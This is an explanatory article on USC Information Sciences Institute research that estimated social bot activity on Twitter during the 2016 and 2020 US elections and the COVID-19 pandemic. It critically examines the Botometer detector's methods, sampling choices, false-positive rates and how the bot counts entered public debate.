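# USC Information Sciences Institute research on social bots and election disinformation

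## How USC researchers counted bots in the 2016 US election

The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) is a computing research centre in Marina del Rey, California, and part of the engineering school of the University of Southern California (USC). Keith Uncapher, a computer scientist from the think tank RAND, founded it in 1972 with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Origins*. Emilio Ferrara joined ISI from Indiana University in 2015, according to PeerJ's page *Emilio Ferrara*. He leads a team that studies manipulation on social media, and his collaborators at ISI have included Kristina Lerman, Adam Badawy and Luca Luceri. On 7 November 2016, the day before the presidential election, Ferrara and a visiting researcher, Alessandro Bessi, published *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*,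 the study that made the group well known. They estimated that some 400,000 bots had written nearly a fifth of the election discussion on Twitter.

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software, but definitions vary. The 2016 study described accounts that imitate people and hide that they are artificial. *Bots, elections, and social media*, a later overview by Ferrara, counts any account "predominantly controlled by software", whatever its purpose. Bots commonly work through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs read from or post to a platform. Researchers collect tweets the same way. They cannot see who or what is posting, so they infer it from behaviour, and sometimes they count a human account as a bot, which is called a false positive.

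### The detector

Bessi and Ferrara used BotOrNot, a detector that Ferrara and colleagues at Indiana had opened to the public in 2014, later renamed Botometer. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) describe how it works in *BotOrNot*. The user enters the name of a Twitter account, and the program fetches the account's profile data, its recent tweets and recent tweets that mention it. It then computes more than 1,000 numbers, or features, from them.

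The features fall into six classes. Network features describe who retweets and mentions whom around the account, and which hashtags occur together. User features come from the profile, such as language, location and creation date. Friends features summarise the account's contacts, such as their median follower count. Temporal features describe the timing pattern of its posts. Content features cover parts of speech and other linguistic cues, and sentiment features cover emotional tone.

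A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, then turns these numbers into a bot score between 0 and 1. Each tree applies a branching series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the account tweets more than a certain number of times a day. The score is roughly the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. BotOrNot has seven forests, one for each class of features and one that combines all the classes to produce the overall score.

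Davis and colleagues built the forests using accounts already known to be bots or humans. They took about 15,000 bots from a list that another research team had published in 2011, added about 16,000 human accounts, and gathered 5.6 million tweets by or about them. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) explain in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that the earlier team had caught its bots with honeypots, which are decoy accounts that attract spammers. A high bot score in 2016 therefore meant that an account resembled bots from several years earlier, and was not direct evidence that a program controlled it.

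Davis and colleagues report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.95 for BotOrNot. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen known bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since the AUC measures ranking and involves no threshold, a value of 0.95 does not mean that 95 percent of accounts get the right label. Bessi and Ferrara nonetheless cite the BotOrNot paper for an accuracy "above 95 percent". They also leave out its warning that, because the training data were old, the result probably overstated current performance.

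Varol and colleagues took a sample of users active in late 2015 and labeled 3,000 of the accounts by hand, with help from volunteers. When they tested the detector trained on the honeypot data on these accounts, its AUC fell to 0.85. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent for scores below 0.4 but ranged from 60 to 80 percent for scores between 0.4 and 0.8. Even at the best threshold, the detector misclassified about 15 percent of the human accounts as bots. Retraining it on the old and new accounts together brought the AUC back up to 0.94.

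### From 50,000 accounts to 400,000 bots

Bessi and Ferrara drew up 23 search terms: five tied to Donald Trump, four to Hillary Clinton, and the rest to the debates and the third-party candidates. They queried Twitter's search API every ten seconds during three periods between 16 September and 21 October 2016. This gave them 20.7 million tweets from 2.78 million accounts.

The researchers could not score all 2.78 million accounts. Twitter allowed BotOrNot's users 180 requests per 15 minutes, so even one request per account would have taken more than five months. Instead, they ranked the accounts by number of tweets and scored only the top 50,000. These were under 2 percent of the accounts but had written 12.6 million tweets, about 60 percent of the conversation. The researchers counted an account as a bot if its score exceeded 0.5, which gave 7,183 bots and 40,163 humans. They left another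 2,654 accounts unclassified because their scores were too close to 0.5 or the accounts had disappeared.

The researchers scaled these results up to estimate the totals. Bots were 7,183 of the 50,000 accounts, or 14.4 percent, which implies about 400,000 bots among all 2.78 million accounts. Those bots wrote 2.33 million of the 12.6 million tweets from the 50,000 accounts, or 18.5 percent, which implies about 3.8 million of all 20.7 million tweets.

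Both steps assume that the untested 98 percent of accounts resembled the tested 2 percent. Bessi and Ferrara say the top 50,000 accounts gave them enough statistical power to extrapolate, but a large sample doesn't correct for biased selection. The tested accounts had posted about 250 election tweets each, compared with about three for the untested ones. Bessi and Ferrara list heavy posting among the strongest signs of a bot, so they chose their sample by a trait that raises the bot score, which could make their estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low if someone had operated large numbers of throwaway accounts that posted once or twice each, but the data can't show whether this happened.

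The estimate of 400,000 bots depends almost entirely on the assumption about untested accounts, while the estimate of the bots' share of tweets depends on it much less. If none of the untested accounts were bots, there would be 7,183 bots, about a quarter of one percent of all accounts, and the 400,000 figure would be more than fifty times too high. The bots' share of tweets would fall only from 18.5 to 11.3 percent, because the tested accounts wrote most of the tweets. So if the detector's labels are correct, bots wrote at least a tenth of the tweets even if every untested account was human.

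A second study from ISI shows how much the choice of accounts matters. Badawy, Ferrara and Lerman (2018), in *Analyzing the Digital Traces of Political Manipulation*, used the same 23 terms and the same threshold on a larger collection of 43.7 million tweets. They scored 34,160 accounts that had retweeted Russian trolls (accounts that a Russian organisation had set up to manipulate American opinion). These retweeters were also very active, with about 350 tweets each, yet only 2,126 of them, or 6.2 percent, scored as bots, less than half the share in the earlier study. Part of the gap may come from a newer version of the detector, or from accounts that disappeared before anyone could score them (about 6,000 retweeters have no score). Still, the bot shares in these two groups of highly active accounts in the same election differ so much that it is hard to see why either should hold for 2.7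 million people who barely posted.

For comparison, Varol and colleagues estimated that 9 to 15 percent of active English-language accounts were bots, depending on the training data. Their estimate is much broader, covering 14 million accounts, but it also excludes light users because accounts had to post at least 90 times in three months to qualify.

Bessi and Ferrara also argued that a higher threshold would have made no significant difference, because most scores lay between 0.2 and 0.5. This does not follow, since accounts with those scores would affect the count only if the threshold were lowered. The effect of raising it depends on how many accounts scored just above 0.5, which they do not report. They do mention a small bump in the distribution near 0.7, so a modest increase would probably have kept a fair part of the count.

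Few of these qualifications reached the public. In its 2016 press release, USC announced that bots "produced 3.8 million tweets" and accounted for 400,000 users. It did not mention that the researchers had scored only 50,000 accounts, and the scaled-up figures later entered policy debates.

### What the flagged accounts did

The study also found that bots posted at a steady pace, while humans responded to events. After the debates, human tweets peaked at 60,000 to 80,000 an hour, compared with about 10,000 from bots.

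Humans replied to other humans about ten times as often as they replied to bots. Some of that gap arose because the tested accounts included more than five humans for every bot. But bots also exchanged replies mostly with other bots, even though humans far outnumbered them. This pattern would not have appeared if the detector had been labelling accounts at random.

Bessi and Ferrara found no significant difference between how much humans retweeted bots and how much they retweeted other humans, and concluded that bots were "very effective" at spreading information. But some of the accounts classified as bots may have been busy human partisans, whom other humans would naturally retweet at the usual rate. The study's data cannot show which explanation is correct.

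To measure tone, the researchers used SentiStrength, a program that scores a short text from 1 to 5 for positive wording and from 1 to 5 for negative wording. Subtracting the negative score from the positive one gives a scale from −4 to +4. Bots that supported Trump wrote almost no negative tweets about him and produced the most positive set of tweets in the data, about 200,000. Bessi and Ferrara worried that readers would mistake this for grassroots enthusiasm. But SentiStrength is crude. In earlier tests it had recognised positive emotion with about 61 percent accuracy and negative emotion with about 73 percent. Wording is also a poor guide to allegiance, and the program rated 171,877 tweets with the hashtag #NeverHillary as positive.

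The researchers determined which candidate an account supported by checking whether most of its ten most frequent hashtags favoured Trump or Clinton. They counted #trump as support for Trump and #hillary as support for Clinton, so the method could misclassify critics who used those hashtags. They found 1,867 bots among the Trump supporters and 590 among the Clinton supporters, a ratio of more than three to one. USC reported in a press release that Trump had "a significantly higher number of bot supporters".

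However, the camps differed greatly in size, and their shares of bots were much closer than their total numbers of bots. Badawy and colleagues found the same pattern among accounts that retweeted Russian trolls, and cautioned that most of the bots were conservative because most of the accounts were.

| Group | Accounts | Scored as bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters (Bessi and Ferrara) | 7,112 | 590 | 8.3% |
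| Trump supporters (Bessi and Ferrara) | 17,202 | 1,867 | 10.9% |
| Liberal retweeters of Russian trolls (Badawy and colleagues) | 1,506 | 75 | 5.0% |
| Conservative retweeters of Russian trolls (Badawy and colleagues) | 32,513 | 2,018 | 6.2% |

The difference between 8.3 and 10.9 percent is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. It may not reflect more automation on Trump's side, because a camp whose human members tweet and retweet more will also have more of them wrongly flagged as bots. Most of the flagged accounts belonged to neither camp. Because only tested accounts had a label, subtracting the two camps' bots from the total of 7,183 leaves 4,726 that showed no clear allegiance by the hashtag rule. About one in five of the classified accounts outside the two camps scored as a bot, roughly twice the rate inside them.

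### Were the bots central?

Bessi and Ferrara claimed that bots sat deep inside the network through which election tweets spread. They linked two accounts whenever one had retweeted the other, then divided the network into k-cores, groups in which every account has at least k links to other members. For example, repeatedly removing accounts with fewer than ten remaining links leaves the 10-core. As k increases, the group becomes smaller and more tightly connected. The share of bots rose from about 3 percent at k = 10 to more than 12 percent at k = 100, which they took as a sign that bots became "more and more central".

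But the share of humans rose as well. Both shares could rise because the share of unlabeled accounts shrank drastically. Only the 50,000 busiest accounts had gone through the detector, and the outer cores were full of accounts that had not. Bessi and Ferrara note that accounts in the higher cores are easier to classify, yet they still treat the fourfold rise as a real increase in the share of bots.

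A falling share of unlabelled accounts could by itself raise the bot share. Among all tested accounts that received a label, 15 percent were bots. Suppose that proportion was the same at every depth of the network, and that, hypothetically, 20 percent of accounts had a label in the 10-core and 80 percent in the 100-core. Bots would then rise from 3 to 12 percent of all accounts with no change in how central they were. Testing for a real change requires the ratio of bots to labelled accounts at each k, but the authors give numbers only for the bots.

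A further problem is that the paper's k-core measure counts a link between two accounts regardless of which one retweeted the other. An account that retweets a hundred well-connected others can therefore reach the inner cores even if nobody retweets it. Frequent retweeting is also one of the habits that raise a bot score.

González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, measured centrality more directly, by the number of retweets an account received. They studied the 2018 Yellow Vest protests in France, with about 880,000 accounts, and the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, with about 630,000. They separated out accounts that behaved like bots but had Twitter's verification badge, which mostly belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures. These made up less than 1 percent of accounts, while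 about four in ten were unverified bots and six in ten were human.

The verified accounts were far more central than either of the other groups. Unverified bots retweeted others more than chance would predict, but after controls for followers and activity they were only slightly more central than ordinary humans. These results support a weak version of the 2016 claim, that bots got somewhat more attention than the average person, but correct the impression that they rivalled the most central accounts. Bessi and Ferrara had not separated out verified accounts. They looked through the few hundred accounts with the highest bot scores and found no recognisable organisation, but that check would have missed a newsroom account with a score of 0.6.

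Manlio De Domenico had earlier written about the same referendum with Ferrara. In *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) said bots had "a central role" in the Catalan debate and classed nearly one in three users as a bot. The two papers conflict less than their wording suggests, because an account can target influential people without being influential itself. The earlier paper was about the bots' targets, influential supporters of independence who were sent negative messages.

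Results from other events differ. In the 2019 UK election, according to *Brexit and bots* (2021), bots stayed nearer the edge of the retweet network than other users did. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, examined the core of the Black Lives Matter retweet network in June 2020 and flagged between 42 and 55 percent of its accounts as bots, depending on the threshold. Their core is a 2-core, in which each account needs only two links to others in the core, so the result is little evidence about the deep interior that Bessi and Ferrara had in mind. Li and colleagues also found that ties among humans thinned out more after the protest peak where people had had more contact with bots during it, a pattern the 2016 study didn't look for. This finding is a correlation and depends on the same kind of bot label.

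### Who ran them

Bessi and Ferrara said it was "impossible to determine who operates such bots". Governments, parties, private organisations or individuals with enough money could have run them. Bot tweets seemed to come disproportionately from the Midwest and the South, especially Georgia, but this did not help identify the operators, who can fake a bot's location.

Researchers could name an operator only when an outside source had identified it. Badawy and colleagues began with a list of 2,752 accounts that the US Congress had released and tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. They found only 221 of these among the 5.7 million accounts in their data, and 85 of those had written original tweets, 861 in total. The list identified the trolls' operator but not who ran the 2,126 bots that passed on their messages, or who ran the bots in the 2016 count.

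The 2016 study did not measure what anyone believed or how anyone voted. The researchers wrote that bots "can potentially alter public opinion", based on the bots' volume, tone and position in the network. They were less careful when they called the apparent enthusiasm for candidates whom bots praised "all artificially generated", because by their own count humans made up nearly nine in ten of Trump's supporters. Ferrara repeats the passage in the later overview but calls the support only "in part artificially inflated". He gives the size of the bot population as the 7,183 accounts that the detector had flagged and does not mention the figure of 400,000.

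## What the 2020 election and COVID-19 datasets showed

In 2020 the ISI group published two large Twitter collections, one on COVID-19 and one on the US presidential election, so that other researchers could study the same tweets. The group also changed how it used the bot detector. Two of the three main studies that drew on the collections compared only the accounts with the highest and lowest bot scores, and the third used no bot scores.

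### How the group built the collections

Chen, Lerman and Ferrara (2020) describe the first collection in *Tracking Social Media Discourse About the COVID-19 Pandemic*. On 28 January 2020 they connected to Twitter's streaming API, which delivers tweets that match a list of search terms as people post them. Twitter's search API supplied some earlier tweets, the oldest from 21 January. The first terms included "coronavirus", "Wuhan", "CDC" and "China", and the researchers added others, such as "lockdown" and "covidiot", as those terms began to trend. They also followed a few accounts, including those of the World Health Organization and US health agencies. The first release, in March 2020, held 8.9 million tweets. By 8 May the total was 123.1 million.

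The election collection began earlier, on 20 May 2019, when Chen, Deb and Ferrara (2020), in *#Election2020*, started tracking mentions of the candidates' accounts, such as @JoeBiden, through the streaming API. Their first release, on 1 October 2020, held 240.2 million tweets from 20 June to 6 September. A later version of *#Election2020* gives the total as over 1.2 billion. Emily Chen, the USC doctoral student who maintained both datasets, states on her GitHub page, echen102, that the collection runs until six months after the inauguration.

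The search terms affected which tweets the datasets included. The researchers' published sample of election keywords includes the candidates' names only from 12 September 2020, after the first release ends. Before that, the sample lists only "ballot" and three spellings of "mail-in", alongside the account names. The first release therefore probably overrepresents people who addressed politicians directly or argued about postal voting, compared with those who only wrote "Biden". The researchers also stopped tracking Kamala Harris in December 2019 and resumed only on 20 June 2020. The COVID-19 terms were mostly English, and so were 66 percent of the tweets. The term "China" would also have matched many tweets unrelated to the disease.

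A second bias came from Twitter, whose free stream gave access to about 1 percent of all tweets, according to both dataset papers. *Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls this a representative sample of the day's discussion, but Ferrara's COVID-19 study warns that it favours the most popular topics.

Later evidence supports the warning. *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic* (2023) compares the group's 7.6 million COVID-19 tweets from the last full week of March 2020 with 184 million from the same week in a collection that sampled Twitter at a much higher rate. The larger collection showed the volume of COVID-19 tweets falling over time, while a single stream like the group's showed it rising. A random sample with fixed search terms would also have shown the fall. The group's dataset is therefore better evidence of what people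 posted than of how much they posted.

### Why the group shared only tweet IDs

Twitter's rules barred researchers from publishing the text of tweets but let them publish each tweet's ID, a unique number. Anyone with a Twitter developer account could send the IDs to Twitter's API and get back the full tweets, a process known as hydration. Free programs such as Hydrator and Twarc automated this process.

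Hydration returns only tweets that are still on the platform. It can't recover a tweet if the user has deleted it or Twitter has suspended the account. Early on, the losses were small. *"Thought I'd Share First" and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets* (2020), a study of COVID-19 rumours by other researchers, recovered about 120 million tweets from the period for which the group had published 123.1 million IDs.

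But the losses are not random, because platforms remove the accounts that researchers who study manipulation most want to see. In July 2020 Twitter began to restrict QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement whose followers believe that Donald Trump was fighting a secret ring of child traffickers. A team that used the tweet IDs to retrieve the tweets after a wave of suspensions would find less QAnon material than the ISI group had collected live, and might wrongly conclude there had never been much.

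### COVID-19 conspiracies

The first of the three studies, *What Types of COVID-19 Conspiracies are Populated by Twitter Bots?* (Ferrara, 2020), analyzed 43.3 million English tweets from the start of the pandemic, 21 January to 12 March 2020. Ferrara obtained bot scores from Botometer, formerly BotOrNot. To avoid borderline cases, he compared only the top tenth of accounts by bot score with the bottom tenth. The top tenth had posted about 672,000 of the tweets and the bottom tenth about 757,000.

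This design cannot show how common bots were, although that was one of the study's questions, because a top tenth always contains a tenth of the accounts, regardless of how many are bots.

Retweets made up 80 percent of the high scorers' posts and 62 percent of the low scorers', while replies made up 1.6 percent and 6.7 percent, respectively. To compare topics, Ferrara looked for three-word phrases and hashtags that were among the ten most common in one group but not in the other. The low scorers' phrases concerned public health, while the high scorers' came partly from automated news feeds and partly from QAnon and Infowars, a conspiracy website. The conspiracy phrases peaked in the second and third weeks of February, between two periods when the low scorers were most active.

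Ferrara writes that he will make no inference about any single account, yet the paper goes on to call the high scorers bots and concludes that bots promoted conspiracies. His checks give this step little support:

- He reports a strong link between bot scores and suspension by Twitter. But his own table gives nearly equal suspension rates at the two ends of the scale, 2.3 percent for the lowest-scoring twentieth of accounts and 2.2 percent for the highest. The rate peaks in between, at about 3.5 percent.
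- About half of the suspended accounts scored above 0.1. That was also the median for all accounts, so by this measure suspended accounts looked ordinary.
- He found that 9 of 1,803 high scorers in the phrase analysis had Twitter's verification badge, against 215 of 1,037 low scorers. He gives the first share as 0.05 percent and concludes that low scorers were 414 times as likely to have a badge. The correct share is 0.5 percent, which makes the ratio about 41. Even that mainly shows that few of the high scorers were public figures or institutions.
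- The text says that high scorers first tweeted about COVID-19 less than 100 days after opening their accounts, on average. The table gives averages of more than three years.

Ferrara's manual reading is more persuasive. He found that the most popular conspiracy tweets among the high scorers came from accounts that had posted thousands of COVID-19 tweets in fixed templates. This is direct evidence that some accounts were automated, though not the whole top tenth, and it does not identify who ran them. More of the high scorers' tweets had passed through a Twitter data centre that appeared to serve Asia, Russia and the Middle East, but Ferrara only speculates about a link to foreign operations.

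QAnon and Infowars phrases surged in English COVID-19 tweets in mid-February. Only the claim that bots were behind the surge depends on the bot score.

### The 2020 election

*Characterizing social media manipulation in the 2020 U.S. presidential election* (Ferrara, Chang and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar design to some 240 million tweets from 20 June to 9 September. Chang and colleagues, a group that includes four of the same researchers, explain that they kept only the 32 percent of users for whom they had Botometer scores, then labelled the top tenth by score "bots" and the bottom tenth "humans". The bots had posted more than four million tweets and the humans more than one million, so the comparison uses roughly 2 percent of the tweets.

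This changes the meaning of the study's best-known result, that a few thousand bots caused spikes of activity comparable to those of humans. The "humans" in this comparison were the least bot-like accounts, and most human users were probably among the many accounts the researchers left out.

The account totals are also hard to accept. Chang and colleagues report about 103,000 bots and 11 million humans with a clear political leaning, but the two groups should be equal in size if each makes up a tenth of the scored users. The human total is also too high, since *Characterizing Online Engagement with Disinformation and Conspiracies* (Sharma, Ferrara and Liu, 2021) puts the number of accounts in almost the same data at 10.4 million.

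Reports of the partisan balance also differ. USC's *Election 2020 chatter on Twitter busy with bots and conspiracy theorists* (2020) reports that right-leaning bots outnumbered left-leaning bots four to one, and that right-leaning humans outnumbered left-leaning humans two to one. Defense One's *Twitter Bots Promote Right-Wing Conspiracies, Paper Shows* (2020) gives a ratio of two to one for bots. With twice as many humans on the right, a four-to-one ratio would mean the right had about twice as many bots per human as the left, while a two-to-one ratio would mean both sides had the same number per human. Ferrara wrote in *On Twitter, bots spread conspiracy theories and QAnon talking points*, an article for The Conversation, that bots made up about 5 percent of accounts in both left-wing and right-wing discussions.

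Right-leaning bots posted heavily all the time, often in copied or templated tweets with links to conspiracy sites. Left-leaning bots were active mainly around particular events, and their tweets showed fewer signs of automation. Bots on both sides mostly retweeted humans with the same political leaning.

The contrast was largest for conspiracy theories. About 13 percent of the accounts that shared them were likely bots, compared with 5 percent of those that never did. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that bots may follow a topic's popularity rather than cause it, since operators may program them to join whatever topic attracts attention.

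Two other findings do not depend on bot scores. Almost a quarter of users who mainly shared right-leaning media also shared conspiracy narratives, compared with about 2 percent of those who mainly shared left-leaning media. The researchers identified these users by their links and hashtags, so the figures may include some people who used a hashtag to mock a conspiracy narrative. They also examined accounts that Twitter had banned and attributed to state-linked or other foreign information operations. Accounts from Ghana and Nigeria had targeted users who posted about Black Lives Matter, while those from Saudi Arabia and Turkey had engaged heavily with right-leaning users.

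USC also announced that the 2016 study had revealed "what turned out to be foreign-operated bots, mostly Russian", although according to the study itself, nobody could determine who ran them. By early 2021 the group had shifted its emphasis away from foreign bots. Chang and colleagues concluded that manipulation in 2020 was mainly domestic, and that self-organised extremists had overshadowed the bots.

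Sharma and colleagues analyzed the content of the same tweets. They trained a model on tweets that linked to news sites known to be reliable or unreliable, then used it to classify other tweets by their text, the timing of the responses and the accounts that responded. In tests, about a third of the tweets it classified as unreliable were from reliable sources, so the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. They reviewed a sample of 50 of those and disagreed with two.

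Unreliable tweets spread more slowly and less widely than reliable ones. Only 15 percent of all accounts had engaged with a QAnon account, but 66 percent of the 1.2 million most active accounts had. Engagement includes replies, so these figures include opponents as well as supporters. After Twitter restricted QAnon in July, QAnon accounts switched to other hashtags, and most of the activity still came from accounts created before the restrictions.

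### Masks and postal voting

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 misinformation and the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, combined the two collections and used no bot scores. They selected more than 67 million tweets from March to August 2020 that touched on the Democratic primaries. Their broad filter included "vote" and candidates' surnames such as "ryan", "patrick" and "castro", which would also match tweets about other people.

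The researchers inferred users' politics from the news sites they linked to, and their positions on masks and voting by mail from hashtags such as #WearAMask and #VoterFraud. They then mapped about a million users, placing those who often retweeted each other close together. Most users, liberal and conservative, supported masks and voting by mail. Opposition to masks and claims of voter fraud came mainly from a small, dense cluster of conservatives.

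The hashtags show that most users supported both practices. The density of the conservative cluster is less certain because the researchers judged it from the map. They made the map with t-SNE, which reduces complex data to two dimensions and can distort how tightly points are packed. They did not calculate how mixed or separate the clusters were, and suggested this for a later study. The data also cannot show whether the users in the cluster were automated or coordinated, or whether their posts changed anyone's mind.

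### After free access ended

In February 2023, Twitter (now X) announced the end of free access to its API. Under the prices it introduced that spring, a million tweets a month cost $5,000. At that rate, retrieving all the tweets in the first election release from their IDs would take 20 years and cost $1.2 million. The IDs are still public, but in practice only teams that had retrieved the tweets earlier can still work with them.

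Botometer depended on the API for every new score. It now offers only archived scores, based on data from before mid-2023, so it cannot assess accounts opened later. The group therefore could not repeat its 2020 design in 2024.

For the 2024 US presidential election, Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues built their own scraper, a program that collects posts without the official API (*A Public Dataset Tracking Social Media Discourse*, 2024). It gathered 22 million public posts from X between 1 May and 31 July 2024, again by keyword. That is about 240,000 posts a day, compared with three million a day in the first 2020 release. Because the collection methods differ, these figures can't be used to compare how much people discussed each election. X's terms have banned scraping without written consent since September 2023, which makes it a precarious substitute for the API. Researchers also turned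 to other platforms. *Tracking the 2024 US Presidential Election Chatter on TikTok* (2024) presents a public dataset of TikTok posts.

Another route is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms, including X, to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data that is not public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Research under Article 40 must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections there, so a study of an American election would qualify only if it also addressed those risks.

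## Whether the bot counts can be trusted, and how they entered policy debates

The ISI group's bot counts depend on a detector that misses some bots and wrongly flags some humans. Because humans far outnumber bots, wrongly flagged humans can make up much of a count even if the detector flags only a small share of them.

### What a flagged share implies

Suppose that a share p of all accounts are bots. If the detector catches a share s of the bots and wrongly flags a share f of the humans, then the share of accounts it flags is q = sp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives the prevalence, or true share of bots:

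p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the 2016 election study, q was 14.4 percent for the 50,000 busiest accounts. Bessi and Ferrara did not measure s or f for those accounts, so the values in this table are only illustrative.

| Humans wrongly flagged (f) | True bot share if the detector catches 80% of bots | True bot share if it catches 50% of bots |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 20.9% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 11.0% |
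| 14.4% | 0% | 0% |

A detector that mislabeled 14.4 percent of humans as bots would have produced the published figure even if there were no bots. A detector that mislabeled few humans but missed half the bots would have produced a figure that was too low.

The best measurement from the period is the 15 percent false-positive rate that Varol and colleagues found in their hand-labelled accounts. At face value, false positives at that rate would account for the entire 2016 figure. The rate in an ordinary population was probably lower, because they had drawn equal numbers of accounts from each tenth of the score range, which overrepresents humans with high scores. When they reweighted the sample to match the 14 million accounts it came from, the classifier mislabelled about 14 percent of accounts. They do not report how many of those errors were flagged humans and how many were missed bots,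 and the true share of bots depends on that split. The hand labels were also uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed on only 75 percent of accounts.

As long as a detector flags bots more readily than humans, the share of humans it wrongly flags cannot exceed the share of all accounts it flags. Badawy and colleagues' detector flagged 6.2 percent of the accounts that had retweeted Russian trolls, so it wrongly flagged at most 6.2 percent of the humans among them. If that limit also held for the 2016 sample, at least 9 percent of the accounts in it were bots, even assuming the detector caught every bot. The limit may not apply to that sample, though, because the two studies may have used different versions of the detector.

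### Are the counts circular?

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, call Botometer-based bot counts "a textbook example of circular reasoning". Researchers have to choose the score above which an account counts as a bot, and a lower threshold gives a higher count. The threshold that minimises errors depends on how common bots are, because a borderline account is more likely to be a bot where bots are common. So researchers need to know the prevalence of bots before choosing the threshold they will use to measure it.

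This is right about raw counts, but researchers can use the formula to correct them. They can hand-label random samples of flagged and unflagged accounts from the population they are studying, estimate s and f, and then calculate p, whichever threshold they use. Epidemiologists do the same with imperfect medical tests. The circularity is real when nobody knows the error rates in the population studied, as was the case in 2016.

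The best-known estimate of bots on Twitter as a whole, the 9 to 15 percent published by Varol and colleagues, also depends on the mix of bots and humans in their labelled accounts. They chose that mix themselves, then picked the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on those accounts. The estimate later became an input to the detector. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) describes a second score, the "complete automation probability", which combines the detector's output with an assumption about how common bots are. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, that assumption was 15 percent.

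Ferrara defends the counts in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). He reviews seven studies, including the 2016 one, and concludes that 9 to 21 percent of Twitter accounts engage in spam, averaging about 12.5 percent. He argues that the studies' accuracy, typically above 80 percent and often above 90, makes the estimates "reliable and robust".

A highly accurate detector can still miscount bots. If 12.5 percent of accounts are bots, humans outnumber them seven to one, so the count is right only if the detector misses bots at seven times the rate at which it flags humans. A detector that correctly classified 90 percent of bots and 90 percent of humans would flag 20 percent of accounts as bots.

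The survey has other problems. Most of its account figures describe particular political discussions, not Twitter as a whole. The 99.4 percent accuracy it lists for a study of the 2018 midterms is actually the share of unscored accounts that Twitter had suspended. Ferrara also reprints a benchmark by Alipur and colleagues in which Botometer, at a threshold of 0.5, flagged 30 percent of the bots and 22 percent of the humans in the TwiBot-20 dataset. At those rates, Botometer would flag 22 percent of accounts in a population with no bots and 30 percent in a population made up entirely of bots.

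### Tests on known accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts, most of which were clearly human or clearly bots. The sample included members of the German parliament and the US Congress, self-declared bots in English and German, and accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled. They collected scores daily for three months in 2019.

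The detector separated American politicians from bots well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for German politicians and German bots was only 0.76. To test how this would affect bot counts, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15 percent were bots, an assumption they took from Varol and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier German study had used to be cautious, 41 percent of the flagged accounts were human, and the detector missed about 80 percent of the bots.

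These figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged only about 2.5 percent of the humans, but they made up two fifths of the flagged accounts. A researcher who counted flags would have reported about 5 percent bots, a third of the true share. A strict threshold can therefore produce a list that includes many humans and still greatly undercounts the bots.

Scores also changed over time. More than a quarter of the English-language bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once in the three months, compared with 0.6 percent of the American politicians.

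Gallwitz and Kreil report a more striking failure, in which Botometer gave 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5 in April 2018. By May 2019 the share had fallen to 0.4 percent. They suspect that Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans, which would have corrected their scores without necessarily making the detector more accurate on other accounts.

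In 2019 Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer mistook 61 percent of the bots listed on the website Botwiki for humans. In a later benchmark by Alipur and colleagues, Botometer detected 99 percent of the bots in a Botwiki set, but by then that set was part of its training data.

Gallwitz and Kreil also object to the detector's training data. In 2019 the largest group of "bots" in that data was still the old honeypot set, whose collectors called the accounts "content polluters" and never claimed that software ran them. This objection weakens the 2016 count most, because the honeypot set was then BotOrNot's only source of bot examples. It applies less to the last major version, since *Botometer 101* does not list the set among that version's training data.

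### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Gallwitz and Kreil examined flagged accounts from two real populations to find out how many flagged accounts in an ordinary study are human, which tests on politicians cannot show.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study that had classed 9.9 percent of German political parties' Twitter followers as bots during the 2017 election campaign. With the same threshold in 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8 percent. They ranked the 270,572 flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and found no bots among those 109. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted only once, and many others had been inactive for months or years. They conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots among the followers is zero. But finding none in a sample of 109 is compatible with up to about 3 percent of the flagged accounts being bots, which would be several thousand.

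The second check used a list of 197,971 flagged accounts from Adam Dunn and colleagues' study of vaccine tweets. Of the 121 that Gallwitz and Kreil could examine, 116 belonged to humans, including paediatricians and public health researchers, and showed no sign of automation. The other five were harmless automated or partly automated accounts, such as a feed of science jobs.

Neither check used the 2016 data, so the results do not directly show that the accounts flagged as bots in that data were also nearly all human. Botometer had flagged only 3.9 percent of the accounts in the vaccine study, so even if almost all the flagged accounts were human, it had wrongly flagged less than 4 percent of the humans. Gallwitz and Kreil also cite a study of tweets about masks in which Botometer flagged 29 of 500 accounts and manual review found no bots, a false-positive rate of 5.8 percent. If either rate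 had applied in 2016 and the detector had caught 80 percent of the bots, the true share of bots would have been 12 to 14 percent, close to the published figure.

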